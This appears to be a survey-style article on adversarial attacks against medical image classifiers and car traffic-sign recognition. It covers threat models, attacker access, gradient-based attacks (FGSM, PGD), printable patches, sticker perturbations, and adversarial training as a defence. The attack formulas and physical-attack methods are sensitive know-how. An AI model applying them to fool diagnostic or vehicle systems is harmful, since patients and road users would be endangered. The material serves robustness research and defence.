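# Attacker access and adversarial attacks on medical image classifiers and traffic-sign recognition

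## Medical and road-sign classifiers, and how to describe an attacker

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a score. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train such a network on thousands of pictures that people have labelled, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until its labels mostly match the human ones. Then they run it on pictures nobody has labelled.

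Hospitals use classifiers to check retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of moles for disease. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the first computer-vision product that can make a diagnosis without a clinician, according to *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018). That paper was one of the first on how someone might cheat such a product. Cars use classifiers to read road signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 leading car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 fit windshield cameras for this purpose (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024).

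An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it, usually while a person still reads it correctly. Finlayson's team added a faint, computed pattern that looks like camera noise to a photograph of a harmless mole, and the classifier then labelled the mole malignant with 100% confidence, according to Carne in *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*. The standard road-sign example, by Eykholt and colleagues, is a sign with a few black and white stickers on it. A driver takes the stickers for graffiti and still reads the sign, but a classifier can return a different label. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), lists this among physical attacks.

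Let x be an image, c its correct label and f the classifier. The attacker wants a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ c. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, describe the attack as a search for the δ that moves the model's output as far as possible while the size of δ stays at or below ε, the perturbation budget, which is often a maximum change per pixel. For stickers, Hamon and Junklewitz, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, multiply δ by a mask M, a grid of ones and zeros marking which pixels the attacker can reach. The noise on the mole changes every pixel very slightly, while the stickers change only a few pixels, but by as much as the ink allows.

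### From patient to insurance claim

A technician runs the scanner from a workstation, typically a Windows PC. The workstation sends each scan in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, to the PACS, the hospital system that stores images and sends them to viewers and software. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) pieced together this layout for *CT-GAN* from the technical literature, vendors' products and their own surveys of hospitals. Radiologists fetch scans from the PACS to a workstation, a home computer or sometimes a phone. A classifier also takes its images from the PACS. Its label feeds into a report, and the diagnosis in the report can support an insurance claim.

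Many people have access to some part of this chain. Some patients carry their scans between hospitals on a DVD, and so have the file in their hands. Technicians and service engineers handle the scanner, and an eye doctor handles the lens of the retinal camera. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor who attaches a printed pattern to the lens so that every patient's photograph is classified as positive. Every scan passes through the cable between the scanner and the PACS, and through the PACS server, so either is a good place for an intruder. Doctors in oncology, cardiology or surgery can usually load files from the PACS with the right credentials. The department's administrative assistant often has a PC with both e-mail and a connection to the PACS network, and Mirsky and colleagues single out that machine as a way in for outsiders. The vendor and the hospital's IT staff control the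 classifier. The physicians who sign reports, the billing staff and the insurer are at the end of the chain, where anyone who can rewrite the report doesn't need to fool the classifier.

### From sign to dashboard

Traffic-sign recognition starts with a sign that anyone can walk up to. Menon (2026) explains in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* that a camera near the rear-view mirror scans the road ahead. A detector then finds the sign in the frame and draws a box around it, and a classifier names what is in the box. In practice, one network often does both jobs. This makes an attack harder, because a detector considers many candidate boxes at different sizes and the attack has to succeed in all of the ones that matter.

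Most academic work on sign attacks had left out the car's memory of signs it has detected. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still registered the sign, but the fourth had lost it within 20 seconds. The researchers call this spatial memorization, meaning that the car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes.

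This kind of memory affects how an attack's success should be measured. A hiding attack, which makes a real sign go undetected, has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise detect the sign. An appearing attack, which makes the system detect a sign that is not there, needs to work only once. Wang and colleagues describe a case where the attack fools the network in half of the frames. The hiding attack fails completely and the appearing attack succeeds completely, although a frame-by-frame score would put both at 50%.

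The last stage is the dashboard or head-up display, and in some cars the speed control. The display does not track the detector's output moment by moment. In all three car models that read speed limits, the new limit appeared only once the car was halfway past the sign.

Passers-by and road crews can touch the sign, while owners, renters and mechanics can touch the camera. The detector, the classifier and the memory belong to the manufacturer and its suppliers, who reach them through software updates. Hamon and Junklewitz point out that an intruder on the update server could digitally produce the same effect across a whole fleet that stickers produce on one sign.

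The two chains give an outsider different ways to alter the image. For much of its existence, a medical image is a file on a network, where someone with the right password can change individual pixels. A car's camera sends each frame straight to the detector inside the same vehicle, so an outsider can change only the object in front of the lens, and the change has to work despite glare, distance and a moving viewpoint. Medical imaging also keeps the patient's position and the exposure fairly consistent, and Finlayson and colleagues argue that this lets the attacker avoid most of these difficulties.

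### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits, and researchers use it to judge an attack or a defence. People often fail to distinguish these four elements, which causes much of the confusion in this field.

The NIST taxonomy distinguishes the goals of breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity (making it produce the outputs the attacker wants) and compromising privacy, which includes extracting details of the model. Fooling a classifier is an integrity violation. Guo and colleagues add the usual split between targeted attacks, which aim at a particular wrong label, and untargeted ones, which accept any error. The split means little for a classifier with two labels, where each input has only one wrong label, but the direction of the error matters. In the scenarios of Finlayson and colleagues, a dermatologist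 paid per procedure wants "malignant", while an insurer that would have to pay for eye surgery wants "healthy". The split does matter for road signs, because reading a stop sign as a speed limit creates a different hazard from missing it.

Knowledge covers the architecture (how the network is wired), the weights, the training data and any defences in place.

Access is what the attacker can actually do. NIST lists control of the training data, of the model, of the source code and of the inputs at the time of use, as well as the ability to send queries. It also counts "label limit", a restriction that applies when an attacker can slip in training images but cannot choose their labels. Some combinations come up often enough to have names:

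- White-box access means that the attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute gradients, that is, how much a small change to each pixel would move the output.
- Query-only access means that the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs, either scores or only the final label, and nothing else.
- Insider access means legitimate or stolen rights inside the organisation that makes, runs or feeds the classifier.

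An attacker with no access to the target model's internals can still try a transfer attack by computing adversarial images on a substitute model and then using them on the target.

An attacker's limits include the perturbation budget, money, time, the number of queries and the risk of being caught. The NIST taxonomy does not treat these limits as a separate dimension, but they probably determine the outcome in more cases than the other three parts of an attacker's description do. Hamon and Junklewitz, who approach the subject from ordinary cybersecurity, hold that an attack is unlikely if a cheaper method gives the same result. The risk of being caught also depends on which images the attacker alters. A reviewer would find very little evidence of fraud if a fraudster altered only images of borderline moles, because specialists would disagree about those anyway.

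### What "white-box" and "black-box" leave out

"White-box" and "black-box" describe what the attacker knows, but papers define them differently. In the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to query the model, and a gray-box attacker falls between the two. Finlayson and colleagues call an attack black-box when they compute it on a separately trained network with the same architecture as the target. Their attacker therefore knows the architecture, which would make the attack gray-box under the NIST definitions. The black-box attacker of Wang and colleagues knows neither the architecture nor the weights. In *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a study of image compression as a defence, the black-box attacker can use the classifier's gradients and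 is unaware only of the defence. Black-box success rates from these papers therefore describe attackers with quite different knowledge.

None of the labels specifies which systems the attacker can access. Someone abroad with a stolen copy of the weights has perfect knowledge of the model but no way to get an image into the hospital's PACS. A night-shift technician may be able to add images to the PACS but know nothing about the model.

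An experiment by Finlayson and colleagues separates access from knowledge by varying only what the attacker knows. In every version, the attacker pastes a patch over part of a retinal photograph. The classifier was right on 91.0% of clean images. Accuracy fell to 78.5% with a patch made from a real image that the model scored highly for the wrong label, to 3.9% with a patch computed on a similar, separately trained model, and to 0.3% with one computed on the target itself. Most of the drop from added knowledge therefore came from knowing a similar model, and knowing the target's own weights lowered accuracy by only another 3.6 points.

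### Attacks at use and attacks at training

Attacks also differ in when they happen. An attack at use, which NIST calls evasion, changes the input to a finished model without changing the model. It affects only what depends on that input, such as the reading of one scan, or the cars that pass one sign. An attack at training, which NIST broadly calls poisoning, changes the data, labels, weights or code before the model goes into service, so it affects every hospital or car that runs the model. Backdoor attacks, which make a model misclassify only when a chosen trigger is present, belong partly to each category. Vassilev and colleagues note that they are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at use.

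The distinction also affects who has to be trusted. A hospital can secure its image archive (PACS) and still install a model that someone tampered with at a supplier a year earlier.

### Four awkward attackers

A clinician who can edit scans but knows nothing about the model is usually called a black-box attacker, a label that understates what the clinician can do. The clinician cannot compute adversarial noise without some model to compute it on, but full control of the input makes it possible to forge the evidence in the scan. Mirsky and colleagues trained image-generating networks on a free dataset of 888 CT scans to add lung cancers to scans or remove them, without using the internals of the system they meant to fool. A leading cancer-screening model then misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered, and the three radiologists who read the scans misdiagnosed most of them. These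 scans are not typical adversarial examples, since people misread them too. The classifier is giving a reasonable label to a false image, so making it resistant to small perturbations would not obviously help.

A car owner has the weakest form of query-only access. They can test their own car as often as they like, but they see only a symbol on the dashboard, which appears late and without a score. Wang and colleagues had this kind of access to four borrowed or rented cars. They drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign, and made three runs for each combination of car, sign and attack. They wrote that they lacked the means for thirty or more. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. At 5 mph, a thousand approaches of 50 metres would take a little over six hours of driving, which is tedious but possible.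 The harder part would be printing and mounting a new pattern for each approach. Owners also have little reason to fool their own cars, so this access is mainly useful for testing attacks on other people's cars of the same model.

In another case, a hospital runs a model whose weights are public. Everyone has white-box access to the model, but hardly anyone can submit an image to the hospital's copy. Publication most helps insiders, such as the clinician from the first case, who had to forge a tumour and can now compute noise that a colleague would not notice. Partial publication is probably more common. Finlayson and colleagues observe that most successful medical classifiers start from one of a few standard networks, and they expect the architectures to be public because medicine values peer review. If the hospital has retrained the public model on its own patients' data, outsiders have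 only a model similar to the one it uses.

In the last case, a vandal removes a stop sign. The car drives through the junction, just as it would after a perfect hiding attack, and the vandal needs no knowledge of any model. This is not an adversarial example by the definitions above, since the detector is correct that no sign is there, but it is still the right baseline for judging more sophisticated attacks. Hamon and Junklewitz tried to reproduce a published sticker attack, found that it took considerable time and expertise even in a laboratory, and remarked that randomly defacing a sign might achieve something similar. Stickers are more discreet than removing the sign. Human drivers still see a stop sign and stop, so nobody reports it missing, and the harm falls on the cars that rely on the camera.

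The table below lists who could plausibly have each kind of access. One person can have several kinds, and insiders usually do.

| Access | Medical images | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| White-box access (architecture, weights, gradients) | The vendor; hospital IT staff, if the model runs on site in readable form; anyone, if the weights are public | The manufacturer and its suppliers; an intruder on their servers |
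| Query-only access, with scores | Clinicians, if the product displays scores; customers of a cloud service that returns them | The manufacturer's test engineers |
| Query-only access, final label only | Clinicians and other staff who use the product; claimants who learn only the outcome | Owners, renters and mechanics, through the display |
| No access to the target, only a substitute model | Anyone with public medical images and a standard network | Anyone with public sign images and a standard detector |
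| Control of the physical scene | The patient, the technician, the clinician who takes the photograph | Anyone who can reach the roadside |
| Control of the digital image before classification | Staff with rights on the scanner workstation or PACS; intruders on the network; patients who carry their own discs | The manufacturer; someone who has broken into the car's computer |
| Control of training data, weights or code | The vendor, its data suppliers, hospitals that contribute labelled images | The manufacturer, its suppliers, whoever controls software updates |
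| Control of what happens after classification | Physicians who sign reports, billing staff, the insurer | The manufacturer, through the display and speed-control software |

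## Attacks by someone who has the model

To train a classifier, developers compute how a small change to each weight would affect the classifier's error, then adjust the weights to reduce it. Anyone who has the trained network can run the same computation on an image. They keep the weights fixed, compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the error, and adjust the pixels to increase it. The computation runs backwards through every layer of the network, so it needs white-box access.

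### One step along the gradient

Let L(x, c) be the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label c a low probability. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one entry gᵢ for each input value. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ, c) ≈ L(x, c) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants to maximize the right-hand side while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each term involves only one input value, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, using +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives δ = ε · sign(g), which raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived this attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and called it the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient computation per image.

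They also had an explanation for why changes too small to see can do so much, and a linear model makes it easy to follow. A typical classifier takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, which makes 150,528 inputs. Suppose the model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and converts the score to a probability of disease with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose also that the weights average 0.001 in absolute value, and that ε is 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by

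0.02 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 3

For an image with a score of −1.5, the attack raises the score to +1.5 and the disease probability from 18% to 82%.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change this model's score. If every input moved up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.008, assuming the weights are all of similar size. The attack therefore shifts the score nearly 400 times as much as noise that looks much the same to a person. That ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with image resolution.

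For a linear model like this one, the gradient-sign step is the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, with a much larger ε of 0.25, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks are not linear, and how far the explanation applies to them is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks share the weakness of linear models because developers build them out of nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should share a region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more region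 boundaries than a path in a random direction. The arithmetic above still shows that many small changes can add up, but it probably does not fully explain adversarial attacks on deep networks.

### Many small steps

The one-step attack uses the gradient at the original image, and that gradient goes out of date as soon as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes it after each of many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update like this, in slightly different notation:

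xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, c)) )

Here α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget ε. When the budget is a maximum change per pixel, the projection clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) also clips the result to the valid brightness range.

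The step size α and the limit ε are separate quantities. With α = 0.002 and ε = 0.02, a pixel needs ten steps in the same direction to reach its limit, and its value can move back if the gradient changes sign. The one-step attack is the special case with a single step and α = ε. The formula in the 2018 paper by Finlayson and colleagues uses ε for both quantities, probably by mistake. Taken literally, it would restrict each pixel to its original value or one of its two limits, and the attacker would lose most of the benefit of taking small steps.

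PGD could get stuck on a low peak of the loss and miss a much higher one nearby. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points inside the budget around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different peaks, which were far apart but all about the same height. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from small images (handwritten digits and thumbnails) and does not prove the conjecture. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that PGD has since become the standard benchmark for defences.

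### A patch that works on any image

PGD noise fits one image, so an attacker with a thousand scans has to compute it a thousand times and needs access to every file. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on making the change invisible and looked for a single pattern that works anywhere. Let A(p, x, l, t) be the image x with the patch p pasted at location l after a rotation or rescaling t. They searched for the patch that maximises

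E[ log P(c* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where c* is the label the attacker wants and E is the average over many images, locations and transformations. At each step the attacker samples a few of these combinations, averages their gradients and adjusts the patch.

In "Adversarial Patch", a classifier labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed sticker was added to the table, it returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, worked much less well. The paper's explanation is that training forces a classifier to give one label to a picture with several objects in it, so it learns to go by the most salient object, and the sticker is more salient than any real object.

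People who do not have the model can also use a patch to attack it. Someone with white-box access computes the pattern once and posts it online for others to print. Brown and colleagues computed patches on four networks and found that they also worked on a fifth, though a patch needs to be considerably larger to succeed reliably on a network it was not computed on. Their patch had some effect on a phone app made by another company, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

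### Three medical classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on medical images. They took ResNet-50, a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs, and retrained it on public images for three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease serious enough for a referral, detecting a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and telling melanoma from harmless moles. For the first two tasks, they split the images by patient, so no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The noise attack used 20 PGD steps with ε = 0.02.

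The earlier patch results for eye photographs come from this experiment. The table adds the noise attack and the other two tasks, and gives the share of images the classifiers still labelled correctly. "Black-box" again means the team computed the attack on a separately trained network with the same architecture.

| Input | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
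| PGD noise, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD noise, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

These models choose between two labels, so if the attack merely confused a classifier, it would still get about half of the images right by guessing. At 0% accuracy, the attacker decides the answer every time. The models' average confidence also rose, from 90–96% on clean images to 100% under white-box noise, so a hospital that sent only low-confidence images to a human would have caught none of these errors.

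How well the noise carried over from one network to another varied greatly with the type of image. For eye photographs, the attacker's choice of network made almost no difference. For skin photographs, the classifier still got more than a third of the images right. Patches worked better than noise on X-rays and skin photographs, perhaps because they change the image much more and because averaging over many images makes them less dependent on the particular network used.

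On chest X-rays, the patch from a real image did more harm than the table suggests. Accuracy stayed at 92.1%, but the paper also reports the AUROC, which is the chance that the model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. It fell from 0.937 to 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Most of the test X-rays were probably healthy, so a model that keeps answering "healthy" can have high accuracy while missing the disease.

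These were research models, not products. The team built them for the experiment and did no dedicated tuning because the first settings already gave respectable results. They also tested only one architecture and only two-label tasks. Both limits are common in the field. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies. Nine used only two labels, nine tested a single architecture, and every one relied on a single collection of chest X-rays. Ghamizi and colleagues then ran their own tests with seven models, three collections and 18 diseases. Robustness varied a lot between collections and architectures, and some models resisted the attacks.

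Newer medical models have the same weakness, though not always to the same degree. Many are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. In tests for *SafeMed-R1* (2025), models with ordinary medical fine-tuning did well on clean images but fell to about 25 to 26% accuracy under PGD. MedGemma-4B, a medical model whose weights Google has published, lost much less. Its average accuracy over eight types of medical image fell from 68.75% to 54.38%, and its accuracy on its weakest type fell from 53% to 33%. Some of the difference could come from the attack, because an attack that searches badly makes any model look robust. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cites comparisons that consistently find chest X-ray classifiers vulnerable, including some trained on adversarial examples.

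### Why a road sign is harder

An attacker who edits a medical image file knows exactly what the classifier will receive. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the difficulties of attacking a physical road sign instead. The car's distance and angle, the light and the weather keep changing. The attacker can't alter the background, which carries part of the noise in a digital attack. Very faint changes are useless because the camera won't register them. Printers also reproduce colours imperfectly, so the pattern on the sign differs from the one the attacker computed.

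In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported experiments suggesting that the physical attacks of the time did not disrupt detection from a moving platform. They thought this was because a car might misread an altered stop sign only from a small range of distances, and would read it correctly before and after. If nobody could make an example that worked from most viewpoints, they wrote, the subject might be only a curiosity.

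Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found a way to do this, which they call expectation over transformation. The attacker picks a range T of things that might happen to the image between the object and the classifier, such as rotation, rescaling, darker light and camera noise. The attacker then searches for the altered object x′ that maximises

E[ log P(c* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

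where both averages run over transformations t drawn from T. The first term is the classifier's average leaning towards the wrong label c*. The second is a penalty for looking different from the original: d measures the visible difference after the transformation, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about it. In practice the attacker draws a fresh handful of transformations at each step and follows the average gradient. Brown's patches come from a variant of the same method.

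Athalye and colleagues first tried this on 1,000 flat images, each under 1,000 random transformations, and the classifier returned the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. It did so 83.4% of the time for simulated three-dimensional objects. They then 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many angles. The classifier returned "rifle" for 82 photographs, another wrong label for 16, and "turtle" for 2. The attack worked less well on a printed baseball, with 59 photographs labelled "espresso" and 10 labelled correctly.

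An attack that has to work across a wider range of transformations, such as changes in viewpoint, generally needs a more visible change. The team measured colour difference and found that the changes to the simulated 3D objects were about a hundred times as large as those to the flat images. This is one reason attacks on signs use stickers that anyone can see and rely on people not caring about them.

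### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues adapted the idea to real signs under the name Robust Physical Perturbations. Their method searches for the sticker design δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), c*) ]

The mask M limits the change to chosen areas of the sign, shaped to look like graffiti, and the first term keeps the change small. For each colour in the design, the non-printability score NPS multiplies together the distances to all the colours the printer can produce, so only unprintable colours add a penalty. The last term is the average loss for the label the attacker wants, and this time the attacker tries to lower it. The images xᵢ include real photographs of signs taken from various distances and angles in varied light, plus artificially cropped and brightened versions. Tᵢ turns and shrinks the stickers to match the sign in each image.

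Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs because they thought simulation could miss subtle physical effects. The photographs are the main difference from Athalye's method, which relied on simulated transformations alone.

They built two sign classifiers to attack, one trained on 17 common American signs (91% accurate) and the other on German signs with American stop signs swapped in (95.7% accurate). In the laboratory, they photographed the altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, they recorded with a smartphone from a car, starting about 250 feet from the sign and approaching at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. An attempt counted as a success only if the classifier returned the specific speed limit they had chosen.

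| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering | American | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The laboratory test used only 15 positions, so each photograph changes the success rate by almost 7 percentage points. Some attacks also succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the American classifier gave the incorrect speed-limit label a probability of 37% and the correct label, "stop", 31%.

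A more serious limitation is that the researchers cut the sign out of each frame by hand before classifying it. When they used partly random crops instead, the share of signs given the wrong label they had chosen fell to 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one, although the classifiers still misclassified the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. In a car, a detector has to find the sign first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was a direct reply to this work. According to the summary in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the sticker signs did not fool the state-of-the-art detectors of the time.

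About two months later, in December 2017, some of the same sceptics published a physical attack of their own. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, though only with large changes. They called the result surprising because a detector that keeps re-estimating the sign's position should disrupt the pattern. Eykholt's group extended its own method to YOLO around the same time. The sceptics' objection therefore held for the first stickers but not for detectors in general. None of these experiments tested the recognition system of a car on sale, as Wang and colleagues later did.

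Much of the work since then has tried to make the changes less conspicuous. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confine the change to a thin ring along the edge of the sign, on average less than 10% of the image. They leave the number or arrow in the middle unchanged because drivers look there and would notice a pattern. A second network generates the ring, and its training penalises colours and textures that don't match the sign. The training also averages over small rotations and changes of size, brightness and contrast, as in Athalye's method.

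In digital tests with white-box access to four sign classifiers, the best attack success rates were between 80% and 92%. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is an easier goal than Eykholt's. The team then printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight. The classifier used to compute the pattern misclassified 78.3% of the printed signs, and the other three misclassified 43% to 52%.

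This is good evidence that a fairly discreet pattern can survive printing, but it's weaker evidence about roads than the experiments from 2017. The team took the photographs from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and no more than 15 degrees to the side, then cropped them before classification. From 1.5 metres, a sign that fills the width of an A4 page looks as large as a full-size stop sign does from 5 to 6 metres, where a car would normally be about to stop. Even within this range, success fell with distance, which Ji and colleagues attribute partly to the small prints and the loss of image quality.

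### Does anyone have this access?

In most of the experiments above, the attacker has the target model's weights, but researchers disagree about how often a real attacker would. Meymani and Razavi-Far write that real-world adversaries can't get such access, and that white-box attacks are better suited to research and to testing models. Ghamizi and colleagues call access to a specific hospital's model and data unrealistic. Of the 16 chest X-ray studies they reviewed, only five tested an attacker with incomplete knowledge. Commercial medical and car software is mostly closed. Hamon and Junklewitz's point about simpler methods also applies here, because someone who has broken into a company deeply enough to copy its model can often do something simpler than computing gradients.

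Anyone can get the weights of MedGemma and of many networks that developers use as a starting point. A hospital or vendor that retrains one of these has a version that outsiders don't, but that may not be much protection. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes an attack on large networks that turn microscope images of tissue into lists of numbers, which a small classifier then sorts into diagnoses. The researchers used PGD to compute a single noise pattern that makes these numbers as different as possible from those of the clean image. They needed the weights of the large network but not those of the small classifier, which is the part a hospital would be most likely to train itself and keep private.

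Some hospitals also train a shared model without pooling their patients' images, which is called federated learning. Each hospital holds a copy of the model, so an attacker could get white-box access by compromising one workstation, without breaking into the vendor's systems. *Secure yet fragile* assumes an attacker who has taken over a machine at one hospital and so has the architecture, weights and gradients, and it describes this as an increasingly realistic threat. Its experiments used MedMNIST, a set of medical image collections for research, and don't show that anyone has attacked a hospital this way.

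Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's systems and extract a close approximation of the model, but they didn't try it. Even a close approximation is a substitute model, so the attack would be somewhat less effective against the target. In Ji's printed tests, attacks were 27 to 35 percentage points less successful when switched to a different network. The drop should be smaller with an extracted copy, since it imitates the target, but we can't tell from these experiments how much smaller.

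The other defence of white-box research applies even if no such attackers exist. Mądry and colleagues define robustness by the worst change within the budget. If a classifier withstands that change, it withstands every attack within the budget, no matter what the attacker knows. Eykholt and colleagues give a similar reason for studying powerful attackers first, and Ghamizi and colleagues accept that white-box tests help find the worst case.

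I find this argument convincing for classifiers that pass the test.

A white-box test is much less informative about classifiers that fail it, and most do. All three of Finlayson's models scored 0% against white-box noise, but when the noise came from a similar network, the skin classifier got 37.9% of its images right while the eye classifier still got almost none. Ghamizi and colleagues also found that conclusions about robustness can change when the attacker has only the training data, or nothing. A hospital that chose between two classifiers on their white-box scores alone could end up with the one that is easier for a realistic attacker to fool.

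## Defences meant to hold when the attacker knows everything

A white-box attacker can study a defence and plan around it, so the defence cannot rely on secrecy. Researchers have tried three approaches. Adversarial training adjusts the classifier's weights until small changes to an image no longer cause errors. Certified defences come with a proof that no change of a specified kind can alter the label. Detectors and input cleaning leave the classifier unchanged and try to identify altered images or remove the alterations before classification.

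### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each image within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, c; θ) ]

For each batch of images, the developer runs a few steps of PGD to approximate the inner maximum, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Because PGD may miss the true worst case, this gives evidence of robustness but not proof. The method is also slow. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that using ten PGD steps per image made training take about ten times as much computation.

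Mouton and colleagues used a popular variant called TRADES, which keeps the clean image in the loss:

L(x, c) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

f(x) stands for the classifier's probabilities, and KL measures how much the probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the clean one. A larger β makes the model more robust but less accurate on clean images. The team trained models on five public collections of small medical images (32 by 32 pixels) with ε = 4/255, then tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally.

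| Images | Adversarially trained model, clean images | Same model under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue under a microscope | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Retinal scans | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| CT slices, organs | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

Models with ordinary training got almost nothing right under the same attack. Adversarial training also works on at least one larger medical model. *SafeMed-R1* reports that an adversarially fine-tuned vision-language model was 91.47% accurate on clean images and 84.45% accurate under PGD, though PGD alone is an easier test than AutoAttack.

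The protection weakens as the attacker's perturbation budget grows. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports results for one network trained on a range of budgets and tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images. Its accuracy was 92% on clean images, 86% at a budget of 1/255, 67% at 4/255 and 43% at 8/255.

There is less evidence for road signs. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025), PGD with ε = 0.05 cut an undefended sign classifier's accuracy from 84.93% to 12.40%. The nearest figure for adversarial training comes from *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), where the attacker altered the training images rather than the images being classified. That attack cut accuracy on German signs from 99.90% to 22.38%, and adversarial training restored it to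 98.87%. This suggests that adversarial training can leave a sign classifier only about a point less accurate, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would resist a changed sign.

### Why accuracy falls

Medical classifiers seem to lose more accuracy. In Mouton's experiments, adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points, including drops from 88.6% to 76.1% for tissue and from 82.9% to 72.6% for retinal scans. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports a 12% loss of accuracy on skin lesions, alongside a 58% cut in the attack's success rate.

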